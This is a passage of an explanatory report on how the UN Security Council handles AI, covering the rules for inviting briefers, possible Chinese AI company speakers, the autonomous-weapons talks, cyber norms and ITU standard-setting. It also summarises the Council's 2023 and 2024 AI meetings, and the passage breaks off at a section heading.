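# Chinese AI developers and the UN Security Council's debates on AI, and the limits of multilateral AI governance forums

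## How the Security Council works and who may speak there

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has held four formal meetings on artificial intelligence, in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. Government representatives do most of the speaking at these meetings, but the Council also hears outside speakers, some of them from AI companies. Before the latest meeting, Reuters reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers of large AI models had been invited to speak. Press reports of the meeting name four outside speakers, none from a Chinese company. How much that absence matters depends partly on what outside speakers can do at a meeting and what action the Council can take afterwards.

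### Members, votes and the veto

The Council has 15 members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council can bind them in ways the General Assembly mostly cannot.

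Article 27 of the Charter divides the Council's votes into procedural matters and everything else. Both need nine votes in favour. On matters of substance, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a vote against by any of the five defeats a text even if the other 14 members support it. This power is known as the veto, though the Charter doesn't use the word. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the Council treats the abstention as consent. The veto also has effects that don't appear in voting records. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by a New York organisation that follows the Council's work, describes a "hidden" veto, in which sponsors never put a draft forward because they expect a permanent member to block it. Any resolution on AI would need both the United States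 and China to at least acquiesce.

Under the Charter, a procedural decision needs the votes of any nine members, so a permanent member cannot veto it. In the UN's early years, members often disagreed about which matters were procedural and sometimes had to vote on that first. Practice has since settled a number of cases. For example, the Council treats inviting a briefer, a person from outside its membership who informs it at the start of a meeting, as a procedural matter.

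### How a speaker gets into the chamber

The Council's presidency passes to a different member each month, in English alphabetical order. The member holding it chairs the Council, plans the month's programme and usually adds events on subjects it cares about, after consulting the other members. The United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea each arranged one of the first three AI meetings this way.

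South Korea, for example, made AI the "signature event" of its month as Council president and held the meeting on 24 September 2025 under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security". That item covers general themes as well as particular conflicts, so the presidency does not have to win agreement on a new one for AI. South Korea circulated a concept note, a short paper that frames the subject, with a letter dated six days before the meeting. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), South Korea used the note to ask members which risks from misuse of AI were most immediate and how the Council could address them through its existing tools and mandates. It also asked them to share good practice in using AI, including in their armed forces. Concept notes are not binding, but they influence what ministers' staff write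 into their speeches.

The Council admitted the speakers within moments. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), the president declared the agenda adopted, referred to a list of those who had asked to take part under rules 37 and 39, proposed inviting them, heard no objection and moved on. The Council then heard from Secretary-General António Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford University.

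Rule 37 covers UN member states that do not sit on the Council. Rule 39 covers UN staff and "other persons" whom the Council considers "competent for the purpose" of giving it information. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard book on the Council's procedure, point out that competence is the rule's only test. In *Council’s fourth ever vote under Rule 39 rejects a briefer on Ukraine* (2023), they add that the difference between speaking for an institution and speaking in one's own name is political and has no basis in the rule. Under the rule's wording, the chief executive of an AI company therefore qualifies as readily as a professor.

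Most invitations go through in silence. If a member objects, the Council votes on the invitation itself, and the invitation needs nine votes in favour. This detail matters more than it may seem to. In October 2020 Russia, then in the presidency, proposed a former head of the world's chemical weapons watchdog as a briefer on Syria, and Britain objected on behalf of six members. China wanted the Council to vote on the objection, so that the opponents would have had to find the majority. As Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer highlights question*, explain, that would have been wrong, because an invitation is a decision of the Council and decisions need affirmative votes. The president eventually put the invitation to the vote. Three members voted for it, six against, and six abstained, so the man did not speak. (The Russian ambassador read out his remarks anyway,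 as part of Russia's own statement.)

An abstention therefore works against the proposed speaker. In July 2023 Russia proposed a Ukrainian archbishop, who was not allowed to speak because only three members voted in favour, although none voted against and twelve abstained. A permanent member cannot block a speaker whom enough other members want to hear. In December 2024 the United States, as Council president, proposed the director of the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. China and Russia voted against, but eleven members voted in favour and the director spoke. Sievers and Daws (2025) describe both cases in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*. They count 32 procedural votes of all kinds between 2000 and August 2025, including eight in 2024, and judge that the outcome was predictable in all but one of the 32.

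So Washington could not veto a speaker from DeepSeek, and Beijing could not insist on one. But formal votes probably matter less than what happens before the meeting, when members raise concerns with the presidency and the presidency decides which names to put forward. Before the July 2023 meeting on Ukraine, for example, the British presidency told Russia that there was time for only one of its two proposed briefers. The matter went to a vote only because Russia contested this in public. When a name is dropped beforehand and nobody contests it, there is no record of an objection, a vote or a reason.

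### Formal and informal meetings

The Council's Provisional Rules of Procedure, which members have not amended since 1982, offer little guidance on types of meeting. The definitions come from practice, most recently set out in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), known to diplomats as Note 507. In a *briefing*, UN officials or invited guests speak first, followed by the Council's members. In an *open debate*, states outside the Council may also ask to speak. Briefings are much more common. When Malta held the presidency in April 2024, 22 of the month's 29 public meetings were briefings and two were open debates, according to the UN Security Council's *Assessment of the work of the Security Council* (2024).

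The first two AI meetings were briefings, and the third was a three-hour open debate. The format makes only a modest difference to an invited speaker. Note 507 encourages briefers to limit their opening remarks to 15 minutes and states to limit theirs to five, and in both formats most of what follows is prepared speeches. Open debates let more countries take part, which helps states without a Council seat, but they leave even less time to question experts.

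The Council's members also meet informally, including in *Arria-formula meetings*, named after Diego Arria, then Venezuela's ambassador. In March 1992 he wanted colleagues to hear a Bosnian priest describe the war in Bosnia. No existing format allowed a private briefing by such a person, so Arria invited the other members to meet the priest over coffee in the delegates' lounge. Any member can convene an Arria-formula meeting without the others' consent and invite anyone it likes. Other members may stay away, but they cannot force a procedural vote, since the rules of procedure apply only to formal meetings. In March 2018 a briefing on Syria by the UN's human rights chief fell one vote short of getting onto the agenda, and members promptly heard the same briefing in an Arria-formula meeting.

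But such meetings usually produce neither a record nor an outcome, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* notes, though many now appear on UN Web TV. Council members have also held them on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists one in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation, organised by Albania and the United Arab Emirates, and another in April 2025 on safe and trustworthy AI, organised by Greece, France and South Korea. A single willing member could invite a Chinese developer to speak at such a meeting.

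An *informal interactive dialogue* is a closed conversation between the Council and a few guests whom a situation directly concerns. The president chairs it, and all 15 members attend. The Council first used the format in February 2009, when African and Arab delegations wanted to discuss an arrest warrant for Sudan's president and some members did not want a formal meeting. Members have mostly used it for particular countries and crises, so a dialogue about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would go beyond that custom. One reason to do so is that open meetings, according to Security Council Report (2025), are good for conveying positions but do not allow the kind of exchange that leads to solutions. It also reports a long-standing complaint that members read out scripted statements even in closed meetings, so privacy alone may not be enough to produce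 that exchange.

### What a meeting can produce

The Council's possible results differ in legal force and in the agreement they require.

| Result | What it needs | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution containing binding decisions | Nine votes, no veto | UN member states must carry the decisions out |
| Resolution that only urges or recommends | Nine votes, no veto | Political weight, no legal duty |
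| Presidential statement | Consent of all 15 members | A formal decision of the Council, weaker than a resolution |
| Press statement | Consent of all 15 members | A shared political message, not a decision |
| Meeting record only | Nothing further | Shows what each speaker said |

The wording of a resolution largely determines whether it is binding. "Decides" normally creates a duty, while "encourages" does not. Even a binding resolution primarily addresses states, so if the Council wanted AI developers to test their models, it would ordinarily have to require governments to make them do so.

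Weaker texts can be harder to get than resolutions. A resolution can pass despite opposition from several elected members, whereas a presidential statement, which the president issues on behalf of the whole Council, needs every member's agreement. Drafters commonly use a "silence procedure", in which they circulate a text with a deadline and it goes through if nobody objects by then. Any member may object, whether elected, as Malta was, or permanent, as China is.

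On 21 October 2024, the Council issued a presidential statement, drafted by Switzerland, on science and technology in general, not AI specifically. It expresses the Council's commitment to consider scientific advances more systematically. At the end of August 2025, Security Council Report's list of Council documents on AI consisted of that statement and the records of two meetings, with no resolutions.

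### The Chinese developers

Four companies account for most of what foreign governments have in mind when they talk about Chinese AI models.

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund in 2023. It became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering and performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models.

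Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up also founded in 2023, makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. It has released open-weight versions of its leading models since Kimi K2 in July 2025.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family of models, which range from ones small enough to run on a phone to very large ones. It has released the weights of most of them but offers some of the largest only through its own cloud service.

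Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, spun out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Its main model family is GLM, and it too has released the weights of many of its models.

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and, with suitable hardware, run the model privately, adapt it and train away its safeguards. The developer cannot recall it, which matters for security because anything the developer promises to do about a dangerous capability has to be done before release. Researchers and poorer countries value open-weight models because they can study and build on them without a foreign company's permission.

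In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but Chinese developers lead in open-weight models.

None of these companies, Chinese or American, has any standing of its own at the UN. The Charter gives seats and votes to states. According to a United Nations survey of the Council's practice from 1993 to 1995, the Council must invite an outsider only when a state that is not on the Council is party to a dispute before it. Every rule 39 invitation is at the Council's discretion. A company cannot propose or vote on a text, or demand a reply to something a government has said about it, and its home government has no duty to speak on its behalf.

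The Council sometimes invites business people to speak. The NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security's *Women civil society at the UN Security Council (May–August 2025)* records that in February 2025, under China's presidency, the Council heard a private-sector briefer from the Central African Republic. An executive from Moonshot or DeepSeek would appear on the same terms, with about 15 minutes to speak and no part in negotiating any text that followed.

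## Talks on autonomous weapons, cyber norms and technical standards, 2014 to 2026

When the Security Council held its first AI meeting in July 2023, governments had already spent nine years in Geneva discussing weapons that select their own targets, and even longer in New York discussing how states should behave in cyberspace. Both sets of talks work by consensus, so any participating state can block a text. By contrast, companies can write the first drafts of technical standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and Chinese companies have often done so.

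### Autonomous weapons

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols, the latest from 2003, set the rules for particular kinds of weapon. The main argument for negotiating under the CCW is that China, Russia and the United States are all among its 128 parties.

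The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. Despite the name, any party can take part. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because a machine cannot be held accountable. States should also consider the risk that terrorists acquire such weapons or hackers take them over. The principles are not binding, and they do not specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon once it is running, which is most of what the parties disagree about.

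In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task. It was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding, according to a later report of the convention's annual meeting (UN, 2025). That wording let states work on the same draft whether or not they wanted a treaty. The group's Dutch chair revised this "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the group that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

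The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair of the next meeting, in an automatic UN transcript, praised this as an achievement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, takes a much dimmer view and describes the report as heavily watered down. (Løvold's newsletter follows the talks closely and clearly favours a treaty.)

#### The weapons China would ban

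China says it supports a ban, and in a narrow sense it does. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), its diplomats proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. They gave an unacceptable weapon five basic characteristics:

- It carries a payload sufficient to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
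- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The proposed ban, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, covers only weapons with all five characteristics. The paper therefore leaves a wide gap between banned and acceptable weapons. For example, a drone that hunts people without supervision, and that nobody can call back, would escape the ban if it did not also learn in the field. It would not meet China's definition of an acceptable weapon either, because that requires human control at all times and the ability to suspend the weapon.

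The ban would also barely constrain China's armed forces. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't switch off. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako, finds that China kept the same threshold through the 2025 sessions and that this threshold effectively excludes many systems China is developing. An article in Lawfare made a similar complaint about an earlier Chinese paper with the same five characteristics, saying that a ban on such weapons might be symbolic and implicitly legitimise others.

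China's paper sets conditions for the weapons it would allow, including that they must be able to tell soldiers from civilians and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. But each country would choose its own measures to ensure this, and Mako points out that China discloses little about how it reviews new weapons. China has also said that it will support negotiating a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope, so its support is on hold as long as the definitions remain in dispute.

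#### Votes in New York, consensus in Geneva

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show more clearly what states want. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favour, including that of the United States. Russia and India were among the four states against, and China abstained. In November 2025 the United States voted with Russia against another resolution on these weapons in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. China abstained again, and 156 states voted in favour.

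In October 2026 the committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes for, nine abstentions and five votes against, cast by the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief of July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to conclude by 2026 a binding treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war. By the time the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the parties could no longer finish a treaty that year and could at best agree to start negotiating one.

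Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Russia held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. A clear majority backed a two-year plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed.

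Løvold's account of what followed illustrates how a consensus rule changes a text. On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed to know what that was. During the night, the majority accepted "instrument", a term of uncertain legal status, in place of "protocol". At about two in the morning the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

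The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide only then whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". That description has some merit, since the group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate poses little risk to opponents of binding rules, because any of them can still block the final text.

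JURIST and Løvold both name Russia and the United States as the main obstacles, and neither reports a Chinese objection. This doesn't tell us much about what China wanted, because one objection can block a text under a consensus rule, and a government with similar doubts can keep quiet and let others take the blame. China may have done this, or it may have been willing to accept a stronger text.

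Løvold concludes that states wanting real rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. When work under the CCW fell short on landmines, and later on cluster munitions, groups of willing governments negotiated separate treaties, signed in 1997 and 2008. Both treaties ban the weapons outright, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stronger than anything likely to come out of the CCW, but those three countries would probably not join it either.

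### Military AI outside the convention

Armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies and suggest targets to officers, but the CCW talks do not cover most of these uses. In 2023 the Netherlands, with South Korea as co-host, launched a series of summits on the wider subject, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). No state can block a REAIM text, because the organisers prepare it and each government then decides whether to endorse it.

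| Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| US political declaration, 2023 | 58 states by November 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |

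In the call to action from The Hague, governments acknowledged the risks, agreed to keep talking and invited each other to develop national strategies. The Seoul blueprint was more specific, covering legal reviews, testing and human involvement, including human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the blueprint. The nuclear passage alone probably doesn't explain this, since China's president agreed to a similar principle with the US president two months later.

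The text in A Coruña, Spain, had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign.

The United States and China both endorsed the vaguest text but not the latest one. The table doesn't necessarily show a steady loss of support, because its numbers aren't fully comparable. The Spanish figure counts the states that signed at the summit itself, while the count for the US declaration had a year to grow after its relaunch. The texts also became more detailed over time, which gave governments more to object to. Still, differences in when signatures were counted cannot explain why the United States endorsed the Hague and Seoul texts but stayed out in A Coruña.

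The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a separate American initiative. The State Department presented it at the Hague summit and issued a revised version in November 2023 with the first group of endorsing states. Those states say they will review AI weapons for legality, assign senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses, train users, and test systems for their intended purpose. They also say they will build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 to discuss how to carry out these commitments. The commitments are voluntary, and the declaration has no legal penalties, inspectors or complaints procedure.

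The General Assembly has addressed military and civilian AI in separate resolutions. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the first on military AI, which passed in December 2024 with 159 votes in favour, including China's, two against (Russia and North Korea) and five abstentions. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life, and it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A follow-up resolution a year later provided for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. China could vote for the first resolution three months after declining to endorse the Seoul blueprint because a yes vote did not require a state to change anything about its armed forces.

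### Norms for states in cyberspace

The UN's work on cyberspace is probably the closest precedent for AI. In both fields, private companies own much of the technology, the same tools have civilian and military uses, and outsiders struggle to check what a state is doing. Russia raised the subject in the General Assembly in 1998. From 2004 the UN convened a series of small expert groups, whose members came from selected governments and worked by consensus in private.

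The first group failed to agree on a report. In 2013 a later group, which included China, Russia and the United States, accepted that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 a 20-member group proposed eleven voluntary norms.

Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. They should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. They should also help countries that ask for assistance, report software vulnerabilities responsibly and keep supply chains secure.

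Agreement was possible because the group was small, the norms were not binding, and the wording left room for interpretation. For example, the norm on critical infrastructure concerns activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and states disagree about what those obligations are in cyberspace. Without a vote, the General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the report.

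#### How the process split

The next group, with 25 members, failed to agree on a report in 2017. The United States and its allies wanted the report to spell out how self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war apply to cyber operations. Cuba objected publicly that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China had similar reservations.

In 2018 the General Assembly adopted rival resolutions from Russia and the United States. The Russian resolution created a working group open to all UN members, and the American one created another group of 25 experts. For a while the two groups did much the same job. Surprisingly, both agreed on reports in 2021 that reaffirmed the eleven norms.

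A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025 under a Singaporean chair. States adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. The report replaced the temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, and scheduled its organisational meeting for no later than March 2026. The split is therefore largely over, and every UN member now has a seat. But the new body also takes decisions by consensus, and states did not add to the eleven existing norms in the ten years after 2015.

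Companies have had an uncertain place in these talks. In the second working group, a single government's objection could bar an outside organisation from the formal sessions. In 2022 Russia used this rule to exclude more than two dozen organisations, and Ukraine excluded several Russian ones. The rule is stricter than the Security Council's practice, under which no single member can keep a speaker out.

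#### Evidence on compliance

No UN body checks whether states follow the norms. The evidence is patchy and often one-sided, because it comes mostly from security companies and from governments accusing their rivals, but it is not encouraging. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The United States and Britain also blamed Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and disrupted companies worldwide. In 2022 the European Union held Russia responsible for an attack on the Viasat satellite network an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine.

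China's record is harder to assess against the norms. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies believed that the group was preparing to cause disruption in a future crisis. China denies this and accuses the United States of hacking Chinese networks. Even if the American account is right, China could argue that it has not breached the norm, because the norm concerns activity that damages infrastructure or impairs its operation.

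The norms may still have had some effect despite these incidents, since nobody can count the attacks that states decided against. The norms also give governments a common standard for criticism. When the EU condemned the Viasat attack, for instance, it referred to expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. There has also been some practical work, such as a global directory of official contacts for cyber incidents, which opened in 2024.

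A bilateral agreement is a somewhat better test of whether such promises change what states do. In September 2015 the presidents of China and the United States agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to benefit its own companies. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer intrusions by groups based in China. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so there were clearly other causes. FireEye pointed to China's military reforms and to American indictments and threats of sanctions. If the promise helped, it was backed by penalties, which the eleven UN norms lack.

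### Chinese companies at the International Telecommunication Union

The ITU has 194 member states, and hundreds of companies and other organisations pay annual fees to take part in its technical work, which gives them a much larger role than giving a speech. Chinese firms have been among the most active. The best-known case involves makers of surveillance and telecommunications equipment rather than the Chinese developers of large AI models, but it is the clearest earlier example of Chinese technology companies shaping rules inside a UN body.

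#### From a company's proposal to a standard

A standard usually begins with a written proposal to one of the ITU's study groups, which bring together engineers and officials working on a subject. If the group agrees to take it up, it appoints an editor, who often comes from the organisation that made the proposal. The editor drafts the standard, and other participants comment on it or submit changes over several meetings. The process commonly takes about two years.

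When the study group considers the draft ready, the ITU circulates it. A technical text is then open for comment for four weeks and becomes an ITU "Recommendation" if nobody raises a substantial objection. Texts with implications for policy or regulation go through a slower procedure in which governments must approve them. The choice of procedure matters because a standard can pass through the faster one without much attention from ministries.

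Influence over technical standards depends heavily on who attends the meetings. A company that sends engineers to every meeting and drafts the text can determine what a standard covers and how it describes a system's functions. To object, others need staff who follow the subject and have read the documents.

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked ITU documents in which Chinese companies, including the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom, proposed standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Two months earlier the United States had put Dahua on a trade blacklist over its alleged role in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Human rights lawyers complained that the draft standards went beyond technical specifications and resembled policy recommendations,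 and that the meetings included few experts on privacy or human rights.

#### Why developing countries adopt ITU standards

ITU Recommendations are voluntary, but governments can write them into national regulations or public contracts, which appeals to countries that lack the resources to develop their own standards. Richard Wingfield of the rights group Global Partners Digital told the *Financial Times* that African states tend to go along with ITU standards for this reason. The ITU also publishes its Recommendations free of charge, while other standards bodies often sell theirs. The Recommendations carry some authority because they come from a UN agency in which every government has a seat.

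Trade law also encourages governments to adopt ITU standards. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, so a government that follows an ITU standard is less likely to face a complaint from a trading partner.

Helping to write an ITU standard gives a supplier a fairly clear commercial advantage. If a city asks for a surveillance system that meets the standard, the supplier probably already sells one. Chinese suppliers' offers often come with Chinese loans, and many of the governments that rely on ITU standards buy equipment with such financing.

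#### Is the influence overstated?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is one of several bodies that write standards for facial recognition, and it isn't the most important. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission does much of the detailed work on biometric data formats and testing. American and European companies often work through that committee or industry groups instead, so a large Chinese share of ITU proposals partly reflects their absence.

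Counting proposals can also mislead. Chinese authorities have subsidized companies that take part in international standard-setting, and these subsidies reward quantity. Many standards have little effect after publication. An ITU text that lists a surveillance system's general functions may exclude hardly any supplier, Chinese or otherwise.

It is harder to show that the standards changed what countries bought. A government may choose Chinese cameras because they are cheap and come with a loan, and it might have bought the same cameras if the ITU had never discussed facial recognition. The leaked documents show what companies proposed, but evidence of an effect on purchases would have to come from procurement, such as tenders that cite an ITU text and rule out competitors because of it.

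Chinese companies have also failed to get proposals through the ITU when others organised against them. In 2019 Huawei, with support from Chinese state-owned operators and China's industry ministry, promoted "New IP", a plan to redesign the basic rules for exchanging data over the internet. European governments, the United States and many internet engineers opposed it. They argued that it could give governments more control over users and that the work belonged in the engineering bodies that already maintain the internet's protocols. By the end of 2020 ITU study groups had declined to take it forward. Organised resistance to the surveillance proposals had been much weaker, partly because far fewer governments and companies had sent people to argue about them.

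## The Security Council's first three meetings on AI, 2023 to 2025

At the Security Council, a company can at most give a speech, whereas at the ITU it can write the draft that governments later approve. Two people from AI companies spoke at the Council's first three meetings on AI: a co-founder of Anthropic in 2023 and Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024. Britain, the United States and South Korea, which called the meetings, each used some of their speaking time to promote AI initiatives they were leading elsewhere.

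### July 2023: Anthropic and the Chinese Academy of Sciences

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023 (United Nations press release, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*). James Cleverly, Britain's foreign secretary, chaired it. His government was preparing to host a global summit on AI safety that autumn, and Security Council Report described the meeting as part of a broader British campaign. In its concept note, Britain asked how members could promote safe AI, how AI could help the UN's peace work, and how the Council could better monitor the risk that AI would worsen conflicts.

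Secretary-General António Guterres supported calls for a new UN body on AI, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as one possible model. He said AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because powerful AI models were already widely available, people could move them around the world almost without trace, and private companies led the field.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies, according to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). His two main reasons were that people can misuse AI and that AI systems are unpredictable. He said that a system that helps with biology may also help someone make a biological weapon, and that AI systems are unpredictable because their developers do not really understand them. He compared this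 to building engines without understanding combustion.

Clark's main request was for better testing. He argued that governments cannot hold a developer to account unless they can measure what its system can do and where it fails. In 2023 there were no agreed methods for this, so companies knew more than the governments trying to regulate them. Clark was encouraged that policy proposals from the European Union, the United States, Britain and China all relied on some form of testing. *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), his account of the speech, names safety and the political power that comes with developing AI as the field's two central issues this century. He addressed governments in general and asked nothing of the Council itself.

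The other outside speaker, Zeng Yi, was an academic at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and said he was giving his personal view. No Chinese company spoke. Zeng argued that current AI processes information without understanding it, so people should not trust it to make decisions for them. He wanted human control over all AI-enabled weapons, but noted that such control is of little use if the operator has too much information to handle. He also said AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term.

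Unlike Clark, Zeng made a specific proposal to the Council, a working group on AI, peace and security in which experts could study the problems and advise members. He thought agreement would be easier at that level. None of the 15 members, China included, took up the idea in their speeches.

#### What the governments said

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, set out five principles, which he called preliminary. In the best-known line of his speech, he warned of AI "running away from us like a wild horse" (in the official English translation). The South China Morning Post headlined its report *China says AI should not become runaway horse*. Zhang wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also said leading technology companies should make clear who is responsible for their systems and avoid developing technologies that could have serious negative consequences.

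Zhang also complained that "certain developed countries" were forming "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. He did not name any country, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, was also indirect, saying that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", a warning that most listeners would have taken to include China. He invited all states to endorse the American declaration on military AI and welcomed further Council discussions, including on when and how to act against the misuse of AI.

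Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, saw no concrete argument in the British concept note for linking AI to international peace and security, and said a proper expert discussion would probably take years. He also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. To support his case, he read out a chatbot's answer to whether AI threatened peace. He concluded that the answer supported his position, although it somewhat undermined his point by listing cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation.

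Brazil, like Russia, preferred another forum. It warned against treating a mostly civilian technology as a security matter and said the General Assembly was the best place for a long-term discussion. Ghana also wanted the UN's wider membership to take part in developing any principles. Malta, however, thought the Council should push for strong AI governance. Ecuador called for a binding international framework, and Mozambique favoured a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI threatened humanity's existence.

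After a little over two hours the presidency thanked the speakers and closed the meeting. Nobody had put a text to the vote.

### December 2024: Meta, Stanford and "small circles"

The United States called the second meeting for 19 December 2024, near the end of Joe Biden's presidency, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Both outside speakers worked in the United States: Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University.

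LeCun's speech was close to the opposite of Clark's. He saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He said future systems would surpass human intelligence, probably within a decade or two, but he expected them to remain under human control because their designers would build in guardrails. He was more worried about a handful of companies controlling what people read and learn. His remedy was free, open-source models that any country could adapt to its own languages and values.

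According to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), LeCun cited Meta's own Llama models as evidence. People had downloaded them 650 million times since mid-2023 and built 85,000 other models from them. In requests that also matched Meta's commercial interests, he asked governments to help train a shared open model in data centres around the world and to align their regulations to avoid hindering open-source models.

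LeCun's claim to the Council that AI systems could not really reason or plan dated quickly, as DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, a month later. But R1 was also open-weight, and it spread around the world much as LeCun had said such models would. An American company had already made the case for open models at the Council, and this is probably the argument a Chinese developer would most want to make there.

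Li said a few large companies and countries do much of the innovation in AI because training advanced models takes so much data and computing power. She wanted governments to fund research and give academics access to computers, and she proposed a multilateral research institute with centres in several countries. The institute would also set global norms for AI, "rooted in democratic values". China's government would be unlikely to accept that phrase in the sense Li presumably intended.

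#### Blinken and Fu Cong

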